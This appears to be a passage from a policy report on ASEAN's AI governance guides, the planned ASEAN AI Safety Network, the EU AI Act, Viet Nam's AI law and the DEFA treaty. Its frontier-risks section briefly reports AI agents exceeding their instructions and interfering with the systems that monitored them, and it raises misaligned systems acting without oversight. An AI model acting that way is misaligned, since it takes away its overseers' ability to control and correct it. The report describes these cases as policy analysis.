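The nine areas have the same names and order as those in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation published in May 2024. The comparisons with cloud computing and food labels also appear there. ASEAN mainly added regional material on shared data and benchmarks for Southeast Asian languages, along with repeated advice to align with international standards so that companies can trade more easily across borders.

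The 2025 Guide leaves out some of the harder questions in Singapore's framework, which ASEAN was following. That framework discusses how to compensate people when something goes wrong, including indemnities from developers, changes to liability law and no-fault insurance. The Guide has nothing comparable, so it is weak on redress, as the first guide was.

### Frontier risks

ASEAN discusses further dangers on one page, as matters for "future consideration". Malicious users could obtain information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or get help with cyberattacks. People could lose control of systems that act independently. Misaligned systems, which pursue goals that conflict with human interests, could improve themselves and work without oversight. ASEAN also mentions long-term effects on jobs, energy use and water.

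ASEAN says experts disagree about whether and when AI could escape human control, but reports a "broad consensus" that AI at the time was not capable of it. The passage cites no source for this, but it matches the view in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* from May 2024, which is on ASEAN's reading list. The evidence was therefore at least eight months old when the Guide came out.

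The judgement was reasonable in January 2025 but was soon out of date. By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out long technical tasks with little supervision, and leading developers had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions or interfering with the systems that monitored them. These agents did not escape human control altogether, but they showed that controllability was already a practical problem. Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, warned that AI's "breakneck pace" was outpacing most institutions.

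ASEAN lists more sophisticated scams and non-consensual deepfake pornography as future risks, although both were already occurring in 2025 and its six present risks include deepfakes and fraud. The proposals offer little against the more extreme dangers. ASEAN wants security guidelines to consider AI-written phishing messages and code, and it wants researchers to exchange work on safety and alignment. It does not propose testing whether a model can evade human control or help someone build a weapon. Developers outside Southeast Asia build most of the leading models, which limits ASEAN's influence over their design, but governments in the region could still test the products that people there use.

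### Accenture and the Guide's other sources

The only outside experts ASEAN names as having been consulted on the Guide were from Accenture, a global consulting firm. Accenture also supplied the estimate of generative AI's economic value, nearly S$6 trillion by 2038, and its internal AI programme is one of the Guide's four use cases. The estimate covers the whole Asia-Pacific region, but ASEAN uses it to support its claim of an "enormous" opportunity for its own members without giving Southeast Asia's share.

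The case study describes risk assessments, testing and monitoring at Accenture. The firm gave basic training in responsible AI to about 750,000 people and offers deeper training to the 30,000 most directly involved. It has also evaluated thousands of client projects and internal applications. These figures measure activity, and ASEAN does not report how many projects Accenture changed or rejected, or whether the programme reduced harm.

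Accenture deploys generative AI for clients, so it has a commercial interest in wider adoption. ASEAN discloses the consultation in an appendix and credits the estimate in a note, but it does not discuss the overlap between the firm's three roles. There are also reasons not to exaggerate Accenture's influence: the nine policy areas came from Singapore, all the member states developed the Guide together, and member states submitted the use cases. ASEAN could have solved most of the problem by adding an independent economist's estimate and a second outside adviser.

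The reading list is broader and includes the EU AI Act, Chinese and American government frameworks, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, and papers from Google, Meta and Microsoft. ASEAN describes the list as a selection. Every Southeast Asian institution on it is Singaporean, and it contains no work from the region's civil society groups.

The other three use cases are about building or testing models:

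- VinAI, a Vietnamese company, trained its language model PhoGPT on 102 billion words of Vietnamese. ASEAN reports that it outperformed many leading models on Vietnam-specific tests when it came out, at a much lower development cost.
- Thailand's government is investing about US$3 million in ThaiLLM, an open model that local start-ups can build on.
- IMDA worked with companies to build Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that runs benchmarks and automates red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

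These cases support the argument for regional data better than the argument for safety. PhoGPT's results concern accuracy, and most of ThaiLLM's benefits were still only expected. Project Moonshot does test safety, but ASEAN reports only that companies use it, not what problems they have found.

### Malaysia's proposal for a safety network

ASEAN's most visible follow-up on safety was the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe), which Malaysia made one of its economic priorities as ASEAN chair in 2025. The digital ministers endorsed it in January 2025. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then did a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). MyDIGITAL is a Malaysian government agency, and the centre that did the work belongs to a World Economic Forum network.

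ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on the network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its opening lines, published by ASEAN (2025), pair AI's "significant potential" with the need to mitigate its risks. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and non-binding, so it could not order a company to submit a model for inspection. The network is to share knowledge, coordinate research, promote good practice and help members develop national and regional safeguards. CADE and MyDIGITAL do not list testing models among its functions, which would make it mainly a forum for cooperation.

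The network is meant to support the senior officials' meeting and the Working Group. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes a plan for a dedicated secretariat in Malaysia, with a Governing Council of ASEAN senior officials to set its direction. The leaders seem to have wanted to prevent rivalry between the network and the Working Group. In the paragraph of the summit statement that adopted the declaration, they also acknowledged the coordinating and advisory role of the senior officials and the Working Group (ASEAN, 2025). But the network and the Working Group are both supposed to promote research, train officials and work with outside partners. Since Singapore chairs the Working Group and Malaysia is to host the network, they will need a clearer division of labour than the public descriptions provide.

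CADE, a project on civil society's role in digital policy, sees a significant opening for civil society groups because the declaration includes them among the network's partners. This improves on the drafting of the 2024 Guide. But under the plan, officials would fill the Governing Council, and partners are not guaranteed a vote, funding or access to documents. CADE's description of civil society as an "integral component" is premature until ASEAN publishes rules for participation.

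### Is the network operating?

ASEAN has repeatedly postponed the network's opening. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, Kao (2025) expected the network to be formally established by early 2026. Two days after the leaders adopted the declaration, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised a headquarters in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025).

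Malaysia was to present a detailed proposal on the network's institutions and operations to the digital ministers in January 2026. After the meeting, Gobind confirmed that the secretariat would be based in Kuala Lumpur and announced that the ministers had endorsed the declaration, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). Bernama does not report whether they also approved the proposal. In its account of that week's talks with Japan, ASEAN still expected to establish the network later in the year.

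In the most recent official statement on the network's status, Kao told an audience in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 that ASEAN would formally establish it "within this year". The network therefore did not yet formally exist nearly nine months after the declaration. CADE's headline, however, announced a launch, and Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* treats the declaration itself as having established the network. The leaders had agreed to create it, but it would also need staff, money and operating rules to function.

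It is unclear whether it opened between July and early December 2026. Kuala Lumpur is its confirmed seat, but none of these announcements gives a staff size or budget. According to CADE, the leaders had left ministers to define the funding model. Without regular funding, the network would depend on Malaysia or outside donors, which could affect its priorities.

### What has come of the 2025 Guide's proposals

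At the October 2025 summit, ASEAN called the guides a "foundational framework" for responsible AI in the region. An ASEAN-Japan text of January 2026, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026), also recognises both guides. This political support makes them useful reference points in diplomacy, but it does not put any of the nine sets of proposals into practice.

The benchmarks and testing framework would be the clearest evidence of progress, because companies could use them directly, but the Working Group has no public regional version of either. Project Moonshot is available, but it remains a Singaporean tool, which IMDA released in June 2024. A regional programme could build on Moonshot and PhoGPT, but both predate the Guide and so are not results of it.

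Plans for the research exchange are further along, because ASEAN AI Safe would host it permanently. ASEAN also approved a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which Kao describes as offering governments practical tools. Kao expects the network to help carry out the roadmap, so the delay in opening the network may also slow the roadmap.

A separate initiative, AI Ready ASEAN, has advanced public education about AI. In their May 2026 statement, the leaders acknowledged its policy discussions and its research on how prepared schools and other places of learning are for AI (ASEAN, 2026). They also welcomed a shared computing facility open to researchers in all member states. It can perform 4.2 quadrillion calculations a second (4.2 petaflops), which is small by the standards of companies that train leading models. Neither project came from the 2025 Guide, but both could help members use or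 study generative AI.

The economic section of the same statement does not mention the safety network, regional benchmarks or common incident terms. The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, concentrated on helping small businesses adopt AI and proposed a hub to give them tools, training and shared computing. Singapore intends to continue this work as chair in 2027, with shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders, according to Baharudin. Wider adoption need not reduce safety, but it makes the missing tests more important because small businesses are less able to check a model themselves.

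Malaysia continued to press for safeguards after its year as chair. In Manila in November 2026, it called for ASEAN and China to cooperate more closely on AI governance and regulation, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

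## Voluntary guidance beside binding law: the EU AI Act, national laws and the digital economy agreement

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, six months after ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the 2024 Guide. It applies directly in all 27 EU countries and also covers companies elsewhere that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results for use there. A Malaysian software firm can therefore face EU fines for practices that ASEAN only advises against.

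### The Guide and the Act compared

The two texts cover many of the same subjects, such as data quality, testing and human control. They differ in almost everything that makes a rule enforceable:

| | 2024 Guide | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Banned uses | None | Several, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work or school |
| Who decides the risk level | The company | Legislators list the high-risk uses, and the provider checks its system against the list |
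| Duties | Suggested practices and a template for self-assessment | Legal duties, heaviest for high-risk systems |
| Supervision | None | National authorities, with an EU office for general-purpose models |
| Maximum fine | None | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches |

Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

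The difference over risk levels matters most for a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer following the Guide could still argue that such a tool is minimal-risk. An employer subject to the Act could not, because the Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Some listed systems are exempt from that classification if they do only minor tasks, but not if they profile people, as a ranking tool does.

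The provider must manage the tool's risks for as long as it is on the market, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the tool so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. The provider must also assess whether the tool meets these requirements and register the tool in an EU database. The employer must assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of AI's role in the decision. ASEAN recommends versions of most of these steps but does not require them.

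For now, the difference is smaller in practice. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for recruitment tools and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, now begin on 2 August 2028. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

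The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. This somewhat supports the ASEAN officials who thought in 2023 that the EU was moving too fast. It supports voluntary rules less, since the EU postponed the duties but kept them mandatory.

### Why the EU legislated and ASEAN did not

The EU has a parliament and a council of governments that make law together, and a court that can enforce it. In the council, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, so no single government can block them. ASEAN has no equivalent. Fong concludes that a more ambitious text than the Guide "would miss the mark" because ASEAN lacks a central legislature and its members' digital and regulatory capacities are so unequal.

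ASEAN's members differ considerably in their capacity to govern AI. According to *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a policy brief from ERIA, a research institute that works with ASEAN, only six members have explicit AI strategies. Superamanian reports that all eleven have a strategy for AI or the digital economy, a broader category that includes plans with little about AI. A government could pass a law like the EU's but could not enforce it without inspectors who can read technical documents, laboratories that can test systems, and courts that can hear complaints.

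Speed is a less convincing explanation. The EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's April 2021 proposal into law. ASEAN took slightly less time, from September 2023 to May 2026, to negotiate a binding treaty, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA).

DEFA also shows that consensus doesn't rule out binding rules. According to GovInsider's *ASEAN's digital economy framework to cement regional integration*, less developed members at first thought the agreement would mainly benefit Singapore and Malaysia. Negotiators responded with estimates that the largest relative gains per person would go to members such as Indonesia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and resistance eased. An AI safety law would be harder to justify this way because its main benefit, preventing harm, is difficult to estimate, while the costs to companies and regulators are visible from the start.

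### Other models the guides draw on

Most of the outside documents ASEAN cites are voluntary, like its own. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 framework organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own reports on how they apply that code, which outsiders can check. ASEAN has no similar arrangement for its guides.

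UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI is also non-binding but goes further than the 2024 Guide. UNESCO's member states, which include every ASEAN country, adopted it in November 2021. It puts human rights at the centre and opposes the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. ASEAN's governments had therefore already formally accepted that some uses of AI are wrong. The need for consensus can't fully explain why the Guide doesn't list such uses, although governments may have been more cautious about a regional text.

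The Chinese documents come from a government that also regulates AI directly. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to follow state rules on content and training data. ASEAN has avoided choosing between these approaches. In his August 2025 speech, Kao cited American, Chinese and European AI policies together before describing the 2024 Guide as ASEAN's own "baseline standard".

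### Viet Nam's AI law

Viet Nam's National Assembly passed a law on AI on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's news portal published a full translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law sorts systems into three levels:

- High-risk systems could significantly harm life, health, people's rights and interests, or the public interest and national security.
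- Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate users who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or with content it has made.
- Low-risk systems are all the others.

Medium risk thus has a definition, which it lacks in the 2024 Guide, but the definition is based on one kind of harm, deception, rather than on a moderate level of harm. A system that caused frequent but modest financial losses without deceiving anyone could count as low-risk.

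Providers classify their own systems before releasing them, much as companies do under the Guide, but they must report medium- and high-risk systems to the Ministry of Science and Technology. The authorities can order a new classification or suspend a system if the provider misclassified it. A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment before use. The provider can usually do the assessment itself, but the Prime Minister can list systems that need an outside certificate.

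The law is much stronger on compensation than ASEAN's guides. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim even if everyone followed the rules. The deployer does not have to pay if the victim caused the damage entirely and intentionally, or if it resulted from an event such as a natural disaster. A deployer that pays can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. Public agencies that use high-risk AI must write an impact assessment and publish it, except for secrets and personal data. Small companies get free self-assessment tools and help with the cost of conformity assessments, which is close to the support Fong had proposed.

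Some of the bans would be difficult to adopt across the region. Viet Nam, like the EU, prohibits AI systems that exploit children and other vulnerable people. It also prohibits AI systems that create falsified content that could seriously harm "national security, public order, or social safety". Those terms are broad enough to cover political speech, on which members' laws differ widely.

The strictness of Viet Nam's law will depend on decrees, because the law sets no fines and leaves the government to define administrative penalties and the details of classification, labelling and incident reporting. Systems already in use before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The deadline for an existing recruitment tool therefore comes nine months before the EU's high-risk duties begin. It is less certain than in Europe that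 such a tool is high-risk, because the law itself doesn't mention recruitment.

Viet Nam's AI law does not mention any ASEAN document, and its main foreign influences come from outside ASEAN. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's briefing, finds that many of its concepts come from the EU AI Act. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the safeguards to EU and South Korean models and compares the measures to promote AI with Japan's. The definition of an AI system is almost identical to the OECD's. Viet Nam also has a voluntary ethics framework, which the state encourages organisations to apply. Its principles of safety, fairness and transparency overlap with ASEAN's, but they overlap just as much with UNESCO's, so the similarity is weak evidence that the Guide influenced them.

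### The other members

The other large members have combined voluntary AI guidance with binding laws on narrower subjects:

- Malaysia's science ministry published voluntary national guidelines in September 2024. They have seven principles, as the 2024 Guide does, with somewhat different wording, and they address users and policymakers as well as developers. In 2025 the government began preparing an AI bill, which would go beyond the Guide.
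- Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023, before ASEAN had endorsed the Guide. Its values are similar and equally non-binding. Indonesia's data protection law of 2022 is stronger, since it lets people object to significant decisions made entirely by automated means.
- Thailand's electronic transactions agency has published voluntary guidelines for executives and for organisations using generative AI. In 2025 it consulted the public on principles for an AI law under which the regulator of each sector would list high-risk uses.
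- The Philippines' privacy commission explained in December 2024 how the country's data privacy law applies to AI. The advisory covers several of the Guide's themes, including transparency, fairness and human intervention, but the law behind it is binding.
- Singapore's general AI frameworks remain voluntary and match the Guide because they were its main source. A framework for AI agents followed in January 2026. Singapore does legislate on specific harms, and since 2024 it has banned deepfakes of candidates during elections.

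In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said the Philippines would propose a regional legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. ASEAN signed a binding agreement in Manila that year, but it was about the digital economy as a whole.

The Guide could matter most in the smaller member states, because a government without an AI policy can adopt it almost unchanged. Brunei came close to doing so in 2024, when its communications regulator consulted the public on a national guide with nearly the same title as ASEAN's and similar principles. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste have fewer AI rules of their own, so companies there rely mostly on general law and the standards their foreign suppliers follow.

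### What the digital economy agreement adds

ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and replaces a 2019 e-commerce agreement, according to Cepeda's *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). It is due to enter into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after the signing. Members also have to complete their own approval procedures, and BusinessWorld reported before the signing that the Philippines would need to ratify the agreement. Timor-Leste attended the signing but has yet to complete its formal accession, according to Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026).

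DEFA is a binding treaty, but its provisions on AI probably do not oblige anyone to do anything specific. The US-ASEAN Business Council noted in 2024 that the study preceding the negotiations put AI under "cooperation on emerging topics". After the talks, ASEAN (2026) listed AI as an example of the emerging technologies that the agreement covers. *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (Nuval, 2026) also places AI among the areas of cooperation. Cepeda, however, writes of "common rules" that include AI.

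Whether DEFA makes ASEAN's guides binding depends on the wording of its AI clauses, but reports of the signing do not quote them, and the treaty was still unpublished in June 2026, according to Wired-Gov. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Singapore, New Zealand and Chile promised only to "endeavour to promote" ethical frameworks for AI. If DEFA follows that pattern, it gives the guides the backing of a treaty without requiring companies or governments to follow them.

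Other parts of DEFA may affect AI more. Radar Digital reports that the agreement protects source code. Such clauses in trade agreements usually stop governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of doing business, so an AI regulator may need an exception to inspect a system. Wired-Gov expected DEFA to ban "unnecessary" requirements to keep data within a country. Easier data transfers would help companies train models on data from several ASEAN members, though the agreement allows national exceptions for privacy, business confidentiality and security.

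The digital economy agreement is binding, but Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries ready for a project can start it and others can join later. The first projects he mentioned were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, none of which concerns AI governance.

### Singapore's plans for 2027

As ASEAN chair, Singapore plans to align AI governance across the region, alongside investment in shared language models, governance toolkits and training, according to Baharudin. Toolkits could produce some alignment without a treaty, because companies that test their systems in the same way can compare results even where their legal duties differ.

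In her Jakarta speech, Teo argued against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty". Few countries can own every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, she said, so they should concentrate on governing AI well and choosing their own partners. Viet Nam's law, by contrast, devotes a chapter to national AI sovereignty and requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure, with the Prime Minister deciding which ones. This could exclude foreign cloud companies from that work. DEFA might limit such rules or exempt them on security grounds, and Singapore would need Viet Nam's agreement for any further limits.

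### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

Critics of the voluntary approach argue that it changes little and leaves companies with different rules in each country. ERIA warns that fragmented policies hinder innovation and cooperation across borders, and recommends putting AI commitments into DEFA. In China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026), Catherine Setiawan, a researcher for the Global Index on Responsible AI, calls on governments to carry out the treaty in a way that respects rights and responds to new risks, with clear accountability for digital platforms. Defenders answer that the Guide gives eleven very different countries a shared vocabulary and lets each move at its own pace. Fong thinks a light approach suits the region but warns that the same flexibility could make the Guide ineffective.

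The evidence that the Guide has influenced governments is mixed. In 2024 the US-ASEAN Business Council reported that some members intended to use it as a roadmap for national policy, but did not name them. The Council expected new frameworks in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to be the first test of the Guide's influence. Those countries are a poor test because Singapore supplied much of the Guide, and Indonesia and Thailand had AI guidance before ASEAN did. Malaysia's principles resemble ASEAN's, but both resemble the OECD's, so the Guide may not be their source. Brunei's draft is better evidence because its regulator had no earlier framework of its own.

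Viet Nam is the hardest case for the Guide's defenders. It helped to adopt both guides, then modelled the structure of its binding law mainly on Europe's. The law gives separate duties to "providers", a category from the EU Act, while ASEAN refers only to developers and deployers. A company selling the same product in Singapore and Viet Nam must now work out how the two systems correspond. The Guide left Viet Nam free to design its own law, as its defenders wanted, but did not keep the rules consistent.

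Evidence about companies is thinner. ASEAN (2024) describes an event on 4 June 2024 that promoted the Guide to businesses, with Microsoft as "knowledge partner", but neither ASEAN's bulletin nor the council's article counts the companies that use the Guide. The Guide's case studies don't show uptake either, because those organisations adopted their practices before ASEAN published the Guide. Fong wrote too early to observe any lasting effect.

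A useful measure must separate the Guide's influence from that of other frameworks. A bank in Jakarta that tests its models for bias may be following Singapore's framework, its parent company's policy or an instruction from its regulator. ASEAN could ask a sample of companies whether they have filled in the template in Annex A and whether doing so led them to change or abandon a system. Governments could also require suppliers to complete the template when they bid for public contracts. That would make the advice binding on some companies without a new AI law, and the completed forms would show how those companies apply it.
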